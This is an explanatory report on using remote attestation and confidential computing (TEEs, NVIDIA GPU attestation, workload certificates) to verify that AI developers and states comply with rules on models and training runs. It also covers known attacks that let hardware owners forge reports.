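# Remote attestation and confidential computing for verifying compliance with AI rules

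## How a chip can report what software it runs

In remote attestation, a computer chip signs a record of the software it has loaded and sends it to someone elsewhere, who checks the signature and compares the record with what they expected. Confidential computing is a related technique that hides code and data from the people who run a machine, even while the code is running and the data is being processed. Chipmakers and cloud companies developed both so that a bank or a hospital could rent a server without having to trust the owner's staff. More recently, researchers in AI policy have proposed using them to check whether an AI developer keeps to a rule, such as a limit on the size of its training runs or a promise to run only approved models.

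The prover is the company or state whose AI work is being checked, and the verifier is the regulator, auditor or treaty body that checks it. Suppose the prover declares that it uses a data centre with 10,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation) only to answer users' questions with a few permitted models. The verifier does not control the building. An inspector can count the machines, but a GPU looks the same whatever it computes, and the operator can change the software an hour after the visit. Reading the machines' memory would show whether the declaration is true, but it would also expose the models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The prover will not allow that, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

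Gloria Z wrote *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The paper starts from an ideal solution, a chip that is physically unable to do what the rules forbid. A manufacturer could in theory build one model's weights into the hardware, but developers replace their models too often for that to be practical. The remaining option is a chip that can run any software but cannot conceal what it ran.

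The idea entered policy debate in January 2024, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the research institute RAND each published on building governance functions into AI chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) dealt mainly with US export controls, but it also suggested that a developer could use such functions to report how much computation a training run used without revealing the data. Much of the technology was already in commercial use. Apple uses it to block unauthorised apps on iPhones, Google uses it to check the chips in its data centres remotely, and makers of multiplayer games use it to catch cheats. CNAS estimated that the remaining engineering would take 18 months to four years, with most of the difficulty in making chips first tamper-evident (interference leaves traces) and later tamper-proof (interference fails). Alongside verification,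 it proposed operating licences, without which a chip would stop working.

All this depends on a part of the processor called the trusted execution environment, or TEE, which isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from its operator. Confidential computing means running work inside a TEE. Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. The usual form today is the confidential virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer that runs inside a TEE. The hypervisor, the host program that manages virtual machines, can read everything in an ordinary virtual machine's memory, but only encrypted data in a confidential one's.

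### One attestation, step by step

At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into each chip, where no software can read it. The manufacturer also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. The secret key and the circuits around it form the root of trust, the hardware and keys that must be trustworthy for any later check to be reliable.

When the machine starts, software loads in stages. A small program in permanent memory loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the core of the operating system, and applications come last. Before a new stage takes over, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. A hash of loaded firmware, code or data is a measurement. The chip folds each one into a protected register by a fixed rule:

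new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choosing, so a malicious program that loads late cannot erase the record that it loaded. Loading the same components in a different order gives a different final value.

Next the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The chip puts its measurements and the nonce into a report and signs the report with an attestation key certified by the fused key. Without the nonce, an operator could save a good report, load different software and send the old report again.

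The verifier now checks three things. The nonce must match. The signature must lead through a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer must not have revoked any of them. The measurements must equal the expected values. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, publishes these values for its GPUs in a file with every release. It releases the driver (the software that controls the GPU) separately from the firmware, so the comparison needs two files. NVIDIA measures only the registers that matter most for security, because the whole state of a GPU would be too large and its correct values too hard to work out in advance.

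Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service checks attestations for customers, gives a sample report for a pair of NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. The report lists the chip model, the driver and firmware versions, and yes-or-no results for whether the nonce matched, debugging was off, the certificates were valid, and both versions matched NVIDIA's published files. One overall true-or-false value covers all the GPUs in the request. No field identifies an AI model, a dataset or the program that the GPU ran. Producing a workload certificate, a signed record of the code, data and model behind a result, requires additional mechanisms.

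The sample also shows how much the check depends on the manufacturer. Intel verifies the evidence from its own processor and forwards the GPU's evidence to an NVIDIA service. If that service is down, Intel issues no result. Customers can install a local substitute, but it still fetches the expected values and the certificate status from NVIDIA. A treaty body using this method would depend on NVIDIA to handle keys honestly and to keep doing business with it.

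### Secure boot, attestation and confidentiality

People often confuse these three functions, partly because one chip usually has them all. Secure boot controls which software can start. The chip holds a list of trusted signers, checks the signature on each piece of system software, and loads only what passes. Secure boot does not report the result to anyone outside the machine. It also blocks only software without a trusted signature, so a chip that accepts any firmware signed by NVIDIA will run an old version with a known flaw unless something else blocks it.

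Attestation records which software a machine has loaded but does not block any of it. A machine running forbidden software can still produce a valid attestation, so a passing signature check does not by itself show that the software is allowed. To detect a violation, the verifier has to compare the measurements in the attestation with a list of acceptable ones.

A TEE's confidentiality limits who can see the work inside, whether or not that work is permitted, so it shields an illegal training run as well as it shields a hospital's records. It also can't guarantee privacy on its own because, as Gloria Z points out, code inside a TEE can send its data to another server without breaking any encryption. A user who wants privacy therefore needs attestation to know what code is running.

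Commercial systems can release decryption keys only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes an arrangement in which the model's weights arrive on the server encrypted. The trusted execution environment (TEE) produces evidence of what software it is running, an outside service compares that evidence with a policy, and a key server sends the decryption key into the TEE only if the evidence passes. An operator who loads altered software can't decrypt the weights. Attestation gives the verifier leverage here because the operator needs a key that someone else controls. A prover who already owns the weights doesn't need such a key, so a verifier would have to find another form of leverage.

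### The H100 and its dependence on the CPU

NVIDIA brought confidential computing to GPUs in 2023 with the Hopper-generation H100. A program on the server's central processor, the CPU, loads the weights onto the GPU, sends it instructions and collects the results. The design therefore starts with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which requires a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP isolation feature. NVIDIA's driver runs inside that virtual machine.

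When the H100 starts in confidential mode, it closes off a protected region of its memory. Hardware firewalls keep out the CPU and neighbouring GPUs, and the only engines that can copy data out of the region encrypt it as they do so. Inside the region, the GPU computes on unencrypted data at full speed. The memory is also unencrypted, because it sits in the same package as the processor and NVIDIA considers it safe from common physical tools. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the design is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

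The two protected areas then need a secure connection across an untrusted host machine. The driver and the GPU perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over a line that others can read. The driver uses the resulting channel to obtain the GPU's certificate and attestation report. Software in the confidential virtual machine checks both before switching the GPU to a state in which it accepts work. Data then passes through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that anyone on the host can read but that holds only encrypted data. Each end keeps its own count of the messages, so a message that an attacker records and resends fails to decrypt. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can also encrypt the connection directly and skip the buffer, if the CPU supports it.

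Intel warns that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE. One end of the encrypted channel lies in the virtual machine's memory, so an operator who can read that memory can take the channel's keys and decrypt the weights and the users' prompts, and the GPU's report would still show no problem. An operator who can alter the code there can have the GPU run any program undetected, because the GPU's measurements cover its firmware and configuration but not the programs loaded later. Intel therefore recommends a composite attestation, in which a single result covers both the CPU's evidence and the GPU's.

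Two good reports do not prove that the two chips sit in the same machine. An attacker might relay questions to a genuine GPU somewhere else and return its answers. Binding separate components into one trusted system is meant to prevent relay and substitution, but Nertney and Gilson (2026), both NVIDIA engineers, listed it among the problems that the industry has yet to solve together.

### How far the technology reaches in late 2026

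Speed is no longer a strong objection, at least for inference, the running of a finished model to answer queries. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on the company's B300 Blackwell system with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode reduced throughput by between 1.0% and 7.5%. The average loss across seven levels of load was 4.9% with inputs of about a thousand tokens (word fragments) and 2.8% with inputs eight times as long. The advertised figure of 98% of normal performance is therefore near the top of the measured range. To achieve these results, NVIDIA's engineers had to adapt the serving software, for example so that copying some results no longer delayed the next step.

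The pattern fits the design, because arithmetic inside the GPU takes no extra time and the delay comes from encrypting each instruction and transfer between the CPU and GPU. On the first H100 systems, the encrypted link carried only about 4 gigabytes a second. Large models should therefore slow down less than small ones, since they do more arithmetic per byte transferred, but the benchmark covers only one model and cannot confirm this. It also does not cover training.

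Scale has been the harder limit. Hopper systems can give eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, but they don't encrypt traffic between the GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection. Blackwell has hardware for encrypting NVLink traffic, but the software came later. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine and called the restriction temporary. In April 2026, writing on AI verification still described multi-GPU work as unsupported, but this was becoming outdated. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* gives May 2026 as the general release date of a software stack with multi-GPU support for the B200, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the following version add the B300. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink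 encryption.

One server with eight GPUs is enough to serve a large model. It can easily hold the weights of the Qwen model in NVIDIA's test, which take up roughly 400 gigabytes. Frontier training, by contrast, spreads a single job over many thousands of GPUs in many servers. The August 2025 notes list GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs exchange data directly with a network card, as incompatible with confidential mode.

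NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack in January 2026 and says it is now in full production. According to NVIDIA, the rack's 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links among them form a single protected domain. In June 2026 Nertney and Gilson presented a solution for confidential computing across several machines and described the difficulty of attesting dozens of chips as one system. However, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, the list that accompanies the May 2026 stack, includes no Rubin system, and the only processors it lists are from Intel and AMD.

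That list also omits the racks that pair Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's own Grace CPU, and replies on the company's forum conflict about whether they support confidential computing. A reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* says engineers finalised Grace too early to include the confidential-computing feature from Arm, the firm whose processor design Grace uses. A reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* describes the missing support as a limitation of one small desktop chip and implies that the larger Grace-Blackwell systems are unaffected. A verifier should not rely on those racks until NVIDIA documents their support.

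Companies already sell or run services that rely on remote attestation. Gloria Z discusses private-AI designs that Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the startup Tinfoil have in production. Typically, the app on the user's device checks the server's attestation before it sends anything, and the company publishes enough about its software for outsiders to judge what the measurements mean. NVIDIA says Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses its technology, as does a project in which Dell and SpaceXAI protect model weights on customers' premises. It also markets a version to AI labs that run their models on other people's hardware, where the lab does the checking because the data-centre owner might not be trustworthy. Under an AI rule, the lab itself would need to be checked, and it may also own the data centre.

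None of these services is the usual interface for buying access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and an attestation for one server does not cover another. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI agent inside an attested TEE on Amazon's cloud. The agent sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude through the usual interface, which is outside the TEE, so the attestation covers the agent but not Claude. To cover Claude, Anthropic would have to run it in a TEE too and let outsiders request reports from those servers. An auditor could then use the same procedure as a customer's app, without seeing any customer's data.

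## What attestation can prove about AI models and training runs

A valid attestation shows that a particular chip loaded particular software. A verifier wants to know whether the prover kept a rule, and getting from "the report checks out" to "the rule was kept" takes four premises:

1. The chip is genuine and nobody has broken its protections.
2. The measurement covers everything that matters to the rule.
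3. The measured code does what the rule requires.
4. Nothing relevant ran outside the report.

If any of these premises is false, a prover can break the rule and still send a report that passes every check. We assume for now that the hardware is sound, because whether a chip can withstand attacks by its owner is a large question of its own. The other three premises can still fail.

### One answer from an approved model

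Suppose a regulator tests a model, approves it and records the hash of its weights. Later, a hospital sends a question to the lab that developed the model, and the lab wants to show that the approved model produced the answer. The lab runs the model inside a TEE, where a program hashes the weights as it loads them, generates the answer and has the chip sign a report. The report contains the measurement of the program, the hash of the weights, and a hash of the question and answer together. The hospital checks the signature, compares the program and weights with the approved values, and checks that the last hash matches its own copy of the conversation.

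If everything matches, the TEE loaded exactly the weights that the regulator approved, and the answer came from the program that loaded them. The lab can't have substituted a smaller model to save money, or a newer, untested one.

Even this depends on how the program computes the hash. As Gloria Z points out, a lab might leave the order of the values unspecified to hide the model's architecture, or take the hash before the program compresses the weights to save memory. Either choice could let two models that behave quite differently share a hash, without anyone breaking the hash function.

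A model's answers depend on its weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the software that runs the model, and any filter that screens questions and answers. An attestation report that covers only the weights would not show whether the filter was switched off. An inference service on Microsoft's Azure cloud checks more than the weights. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the service's public attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the runtime software and the system prompt.

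WhatsApp's private AI service shows how easily engineers can leave something out. The service summarises users' messages inside TEEs so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review it before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a twelve-week review, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two cases in which an attacker could have taken control while the attestation stayed valid:

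- The system read some settings from a file after it had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have added a setting that makes Linux load an extra piece of code whenever a program starts. That code could then have copied every message to another server.
- The measurement left out the tables that tell an operating system what hardware is present. The host could have invented a device with permission to read and write protected memory, and used it to extract messages or keys.

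The reviewers also found that the app relied on the firmware's self-reported security patch level, and that reports contained no nonce to prevent reuse.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones, giving its reasons. The system now rejects dangerous settings, and a new bootloader verifies the hardware tables. Engineers can therefore repair this kind of gap once someone finds it, but Trail of Bits expects other TEE deployments to repeat the same mistakes. The feared attacker worked for the company that ran the service, which makes the case close to the one that matters for AI rules. A lab could use the same settings-file trick to disable a filter in an approved program.

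A measurement taken at launch can also go out of date. Gloria Z notes that an attacker who compromises the operating system's core after launch could replace programs or shared libraries. Tinfoil reduces the risk with a small boot program that runs first and enforces a configuration file covered by the measurement. AI agents pose another problem because their abilities depend on the tools they can call. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of an agent that silently acquires new tools while its attested code stays the same.

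### What the measured code does

A matching measurement identifies a version of a program, but someone still has to work out what that version does. The usual method is a reproducible build, in which the developer publishes the source code and anyone can compile it into an identical file with the same hash. Without this, a verifier knows that the machine runs some fixed program but not which one. AI labs treat much of their inference code as a trade secret, so they may be unwilling to publish it.

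Even fully public code can fail to achieve a rule's purpose. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves an AI agent's answer passed through a particular safety filter. The filter is public and measured, while the developer's agent stays private. In simulated attacks, the system's checks caught every attempt to alter the filter, the attestation or the answer. Running inside the TEE made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower.

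The filter was much less reliable than the proof. On a set of real conversations, Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. A malicious developer could also keep testing against the public filter until something harmful got through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise proof of safety when they have proved only that a filter ran.

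The hash of the weights also identifies a file without showing whether the model is safe. The hospital in the example learns that it got the model the regulator approved, so the value of the attestation depends on the tests behind that approval.

### Tying test results to a model

Attestation can help with those tests too, by showing that a given score came from a given model and a given set of questions. A TEE can hold both the weights, which the lab wants to keep secret, and the questions, which the auditor wants to keep secret so that the lab can't train on them.

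Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a three-step procedure in *Attestable Audits*. First, the lab can compress its model inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. Next, the lab and the auditor send the encrypted model, test code and questions to a fresh TEE, which runs the test and publishes a signed result with hashes of all three in a public log. Finally, when a user sends a question, a TEE checks the model's hash against the log before loading it, then signs a record linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit score. This last step connects the model the auditor tested to the one the user gets.

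Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a CPU-only TEE. They compressed the weights to four bits to fit the model into memory. They then gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge), a summarisation task, and ToxicChat (a test for toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on an ordinary CPU and a less compressed version on a GPU.

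| | TEE, 4 CPU cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score, higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The audit cost 2.2 times as much in the TEE as on the ordinary CPU and about 48 times as much as on the GPU. (Schnabl and colleagues give the second figure as 21.7, but by their prices that is the cost on the ordinary CPU relative to the GPU.) Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, so GPUs with confidential computing should remove much of it.

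The compression step is a harder problem because the procedure would let a lab audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, on the grounds that the first approximates the second. The attestation proves that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. They scored 7.5 points apart on MMLU, although the GPU run also used a different context size. A weaker compressed model might pass a test for dangerous abilities that the deployed model would fail.

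In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried out joint testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a trial on an NVIDIA H100 in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and data, the two sides read and approved it, and the TEE then ran it on GPT-2 and the biology data. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving data and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

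OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot missed its central goal, because neither side had put real secrets at risk. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests that did, using confidential questions to evaluate Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one H100 in Google's cloud. Two outside bodies tested the model: the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), using prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

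The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how far the testers still had to trust Google. The plan was to let each side hide parts of its code, provided those parts called only approved functions that can't send data out. Rewriting Gemini's software to fit that rule took too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that some of the code would not be inspected. Outsiders also can't reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation. The procedure ends when the TEE releases the test result, so a regulator would need something like the last step of Attestable Audits to know that Google serves the same weights to its customers.

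These projects had willing participants. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to govern AI models in use and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production. Ansari adds that this readiness assumes a cooperative company, and he rates none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

### Certificates for training and other work

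*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), extends the idea from single answers and tests to everything a large AI data centre does. It divides the verifier's task into declared computing, which the prover has reported, and undeclared computing, which it has not. The verifier must establish that each declaration is true and that the declared work obeys the rule. It must also look for unreported jobs in known data centres and for data centres that the prover has kept secret.

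Workload certificates could address every problem except secret data centres. They require secure boot that the prover can't disable without leaving traces, so that every chip runs system software that keeps the records. When the prover loads a job, it declares in a fixed format whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be. The job's code is also part of the declaration.

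The system software then checks that the declared weights and data are the real ones, because a prover could label a harmless file "the model" while the real weights leave the cluster disguised as ordinary output. One clue is how data moves during training. The chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights, so a block of memory that takes no part in this probably doesn't hold the weights.

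Once the software has identified the model and data, it can run the required tests, such as a safety evaluation, and sign the results. If the tests must stay secret, the verifier can run them in a TEE. Alternatively, the chips can sign a log of the job for the verifier to test later.

Baker and colleagues list the middle step, identifying code, weights and data that a prover has deliberately disguised, among the unsolved research problems. In one attack they describe, the supposed training code only copies finished weights out of what the prover calls data. A certificate could record the code, the data and the resulting model correctly and still misrepresent how the prover made the model. To catch this, the verifier's software would have to recognise what the code does.

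How hard a training run is to verify depends on the rule, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Verifying a limit on computation requires only a trustworthy meter on each chip that counts clock cycles or something similar and signs the total. Verifying a rule that applies only to AI training also requires a way to tell training from other work, for example by the number of chips involved, their steady high load and the pattern of traffic between them. A prover could obscure that pattern by adding pointless calculations.

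A ban on certain training data, such as material on building weapons, is the hardest kind of rule to verify with attestation. In a large run, only some of the GPUs handle the input data, so reports from the rest reveal little about that data. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to check a dataset in such a run.

### Work outside the report

An accurate report from one virtual machine does not show whether a second one is running. The hypervisor can start another confidential virtual machine on the same hardware, with a different model and no monitoring, and the isolation that protects the two machines also prevents them from detecting each other. Every report the verifier receives may therefore be accurate while part of the data centre runs workloads that no report covers.

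Gloria Z works out how small that part could be. Take a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and suppose the prover hides 1% of its capacity:

100 GPUs × 10^15 operations per second = 10^17 operations per second

10^24 operations ÷ 10^17 operations per second = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

The total of 10^24 operations is the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. The calculation assumes that the GPUs run at full speed without a break. At 40% of that speed, the hidden 1% would take about 290 days to reach the threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, which the same 1% would need more than three years to reach even at full speed. A verifier who can account for 99% of a data centre's work may therefore be able to enforce the EU's threshold but not MIRI's.

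Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to stop a prover from hiding or deleting certificates:

- **Secure counters.** Each chip keeps a count of the certificates it has produced, in storage where the number can only go up. The verifier asks for a signed copy of the count and compares it with the certificates received. If the chip reports 500 and the prover hands over 497, three are missing.
- **Continuously powered memory.** The chips hold the certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. To show that nobody has restarted them, the system software records the time since it started, or keeps a password that the verifier supplied at the start and later returns it.
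- **Matching certificates to chip-hours.** Each certificate states how much chip time the job used, and the verifier compares the sum with the total available. In 30 days, 10,000 GPUs supply 7.2 million GPU-hours, so a hidden 1% would leave a gap of 72,000.

Counters and powered memory work only while the record-keeping software is running, because a chip that starts without it produces no certificates to count. Baker and colleagues propose a hardware counter that advances with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. Matching chip-hours requires the verifier to know how many chips there are and be confident that they ran almost all the time. Otherwise, a prover could claim that the chips were idle during the missing hours. A prover could also run chips faster than their rated speed and get more work out of each declared hour.

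A prover could also cheat by mixing chips that keep records with modified ones that don't. To prevent this, compliant chips could exchange data only with chips that present their own certificates. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this kind of control may fail if the prover compromises just a few devices. Several clusters can train copies of one model separately and share only their averaged updates, so a few compromised chips could carry those updates between clusters that look unconnected.

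These methods don't cover a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. The verifier gets no reports from its chips, can't read their counters, and can't include their hours in the total that the certificates have to match. To find these chips, Baker and colleagues turn to other methods, such as intelligence work or tracking samples of AI chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. They also point out that a prover who wants to cheat will do so where the risk of getting caught is lowest, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check will catch it. Certificates that work better in known data centres therefore give a cheating state more reason to build a secret one.

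## Whether the hardware can be trusted against its owner

Every check described so far assumes that the chip is genuine and its protections are intact. That assumption is fairly safe for today's confidential computing customers. A hospital that rents a server worries that the cloud company's administrators, or hackers who have broken into the company's systems, will use the host software to read patient records. It worries less about someone attaching equipment to the server, because the cloud company guards the building and would lose business if its staff did that.

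When attestation is used to verify compliance with an AI rule, the potential adversary becomes the prover, which owns the machines, controls the building and may want the chips to produce false reports. If the prover is a state, it can also use its own laboratories to find ways to falsify the reports, and it may be able to give orders to the chips' manufacturer.

CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and argues that the defences a chip needs depend on the setting. The setting is usually minimally adversarial when a regulator checks a domestic company, because the company could lose contracts and executives. A state that signs a treaty and plans to cheat is covertly adversarial. It will tamper with chips only if it expects to escape notice, so tamper-evident chips and occasional inspections may deter it. A smuggler, or a state that has left the treaty, is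 openly adversarial and does not mind leaving traces, so only tamper-proof chips would stop it. According to CNAS, manufacturers do not typically design commercial versions of these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

### What an attacker with the machine can do

In October 2025, a group of mostly academic researchers showed that the attacker does not need much money either. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they extracted secret attestation keys from current Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a prover has both.

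The servers had all of Intel's updates and counted as fully trusted in Intel's attestation system. With a stolen key, the researchers could use a computer with no TEE protection to sign a report describing any software they liked, and a verifier would see a valid signature from a genuine Intel chip.

The theft also undermined NVIDIA's attestation, although the researchers did not take a key from a GPU. A GPU's report can be trusted only if the CPU report that accompanies it can be trusted. The researchers forged the CPU's report, so they could present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own. They then passed NVIDIA's checks while running work without any TEE protection.

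AMD's newest server processors were somewhat more resistant. The researchers recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but they did not report stealing AMD's attestation key. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's TEEs hold the attestation key in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach it. A prover with AMD machines might still steal the key that a record-keeping program uses to sign its workload certificates.

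Chuang and colleagues also broke several cryptocurrency services. These services are closer to a treaty than a hospital's cloud contract is, because they use TEEs to avoid trusting the people who run the servers. One of them, Secret, which had a market value of $57 million, shared a single master key among its servers, so compromising one server exposed the whole network. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence criminals had used the attack by the time the researchers announced it.

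Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not claim to resist physical attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. Similar attacks had already worked on the third generation. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. NVIDIA's engineers take a similar position on Hopper and Blackwell. This position is defensible for customers who rent from guarded data centres, but a treaty verifier needs hardware that resists physical attacks by its owner, and none of the three companies promises that.

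A software update will not fix this weakness because it lies in the circuits that encrypt memory, which Intel told the researchers it could not change on existing processors. In a technical paper revised in April, Intel (2026) describes the same encryption standard, with an added integrity check on some chips. That check detects altered data, but the TEE.fail attackers only needed to read the data. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

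### Registers, seals and inspections

The main remedies, some of which predate TEE.fail, establish who controls a machine and assume that a trustworthy owner will keep attackers away from it. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a statement that a particular machine belongs to it. AMD gives registered cloud companies a signing key that ties reports to the company. Sakurai's scheme does a similar job for several makers' chips and adds about five milliseconds to a check. These remedies help a customer such as a hospital that trusts the machine's owner, but under a treaty the owner is the prover, so the verifier can't assume it is trustworthy.

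The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what a treaty would need. Several independent organisations keep a shared public register of where each chip is. They add a machine only after a majority vote and costly checks, which can include sending someone to inspect it. Inspectors could keep a similar register of the chips in declared data centres and reject reports from any other chip. This would defeat a prover who steals a key from a second-hand server, because the manufacturer's certificate still ties that key to the chip it came from. It would not help if the prover took the key from a registered server.

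The inspectors would therefore have to protect the registered servers too. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident enclosures and security cameras, with inspectors opening a random sample of the enclosures. The prover's representatives would accompany the inspectors, as host countries' staff have done for decades in nuclear arms control.

Random sampling works well against tampering on a large scale. Take the data centre with 10,000 GPUs, arranged in 1,250 servers of eight, and suppose that the prover has tampered with 13 servers, or about 1%. If inspectors check 260 at random:

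chance of missing all 13 ≈ (1 − 260 ÷ 1,250)^13 ≈ 5%

However, the prover needs to open only one server to steal an attestation key, and the same inspection would miss that server 79% of the time. If the traces of tampering last, monthly inspections with a fresh sample each time would find the server within a year about 94% of the time, but by then the prover might have been forging reports for months. A verifier concerned about key theft therefore needs continuous surveillance or tamper-proof enclosures, and Baker and colleagues list designing such enclosures among the work still to be done.

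### Connections that lead to the wrong machine

Attackers can exploit another weakness without physical access. Web browsers and servers use a protocol called TLS to agree on encryption keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation report so that the client learns what software the server is running. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) showed in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an attacker could divert such a connection to a different server. Intel's version of attested TLS was among those affected.

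In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) then described a separate relay attack, in which the client accepts a report from one machine while talking to another. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, using software that searches protocols for logical flaws, and none prevented the attack. A prover could use the attack to show the verifier a report from a compliant server while a different server answers the verifier's questions.

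The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in March 2026. It drew wider notice in July, when SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) listed WhatsApp's private AI service, which Trail of Bits had audited, among the affected systems. In September, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered that service and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast vulnerable. Other developers had withdrawn or changed their designs.

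Specialists disagree about how hard the relay attack is to carry out. Sakurai argues that it works against well-built systems only if a secret key leaks from the TEE, which he expects would require a physical attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point out that keys can also be guessed if a processor generates poor random numbers, as some AMD chips did. The dispute matters less under a treaty because the prover can physically attack its own machines.

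Unlike the memory weakness, this one can probably be fixed in software. In *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar (2026) recommends sending the attestation report after the connection is set up, which he believes can tie the report to the keys that encrypt the data. A verifier could require this.

### The manufacturer's signing keys

A prover that controls the chips' manufacturer could produce false reports without attacking the chips. Whoever holds the key that signs the chips' certificates could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer, certify it as belonging to a chip, and sign reports about work that no chip did. Sakurai adds that the manufacturer knows each chip's attestation key, or the secret it comes from, so it could also impersonate an existing chip. Because the manufacturer normally signs the firmware, it could also approve a version that passes secure boot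 and then reports false measurements. The verifier's checks would not reveal any of this, since every signature would be valid.

The risk is modest when a regulator checks a company at home, because an AI developer that buys chips from NVIDIA cannot order it to forge certificates. The problem is much worse between the United States and China, because each government has power over its own chipmakers. To verify American data centres with NVIDIA chips, China would have to trust an American company's keys. The United States would face the same difficulty with Chinese data centres that use chips from Huawei, which plans to offer its own confidential computing. If a Chinese data centre uses NVIDIA chips, American verifiers can trust its reports more easily, but China has reason to fear a backdoor.

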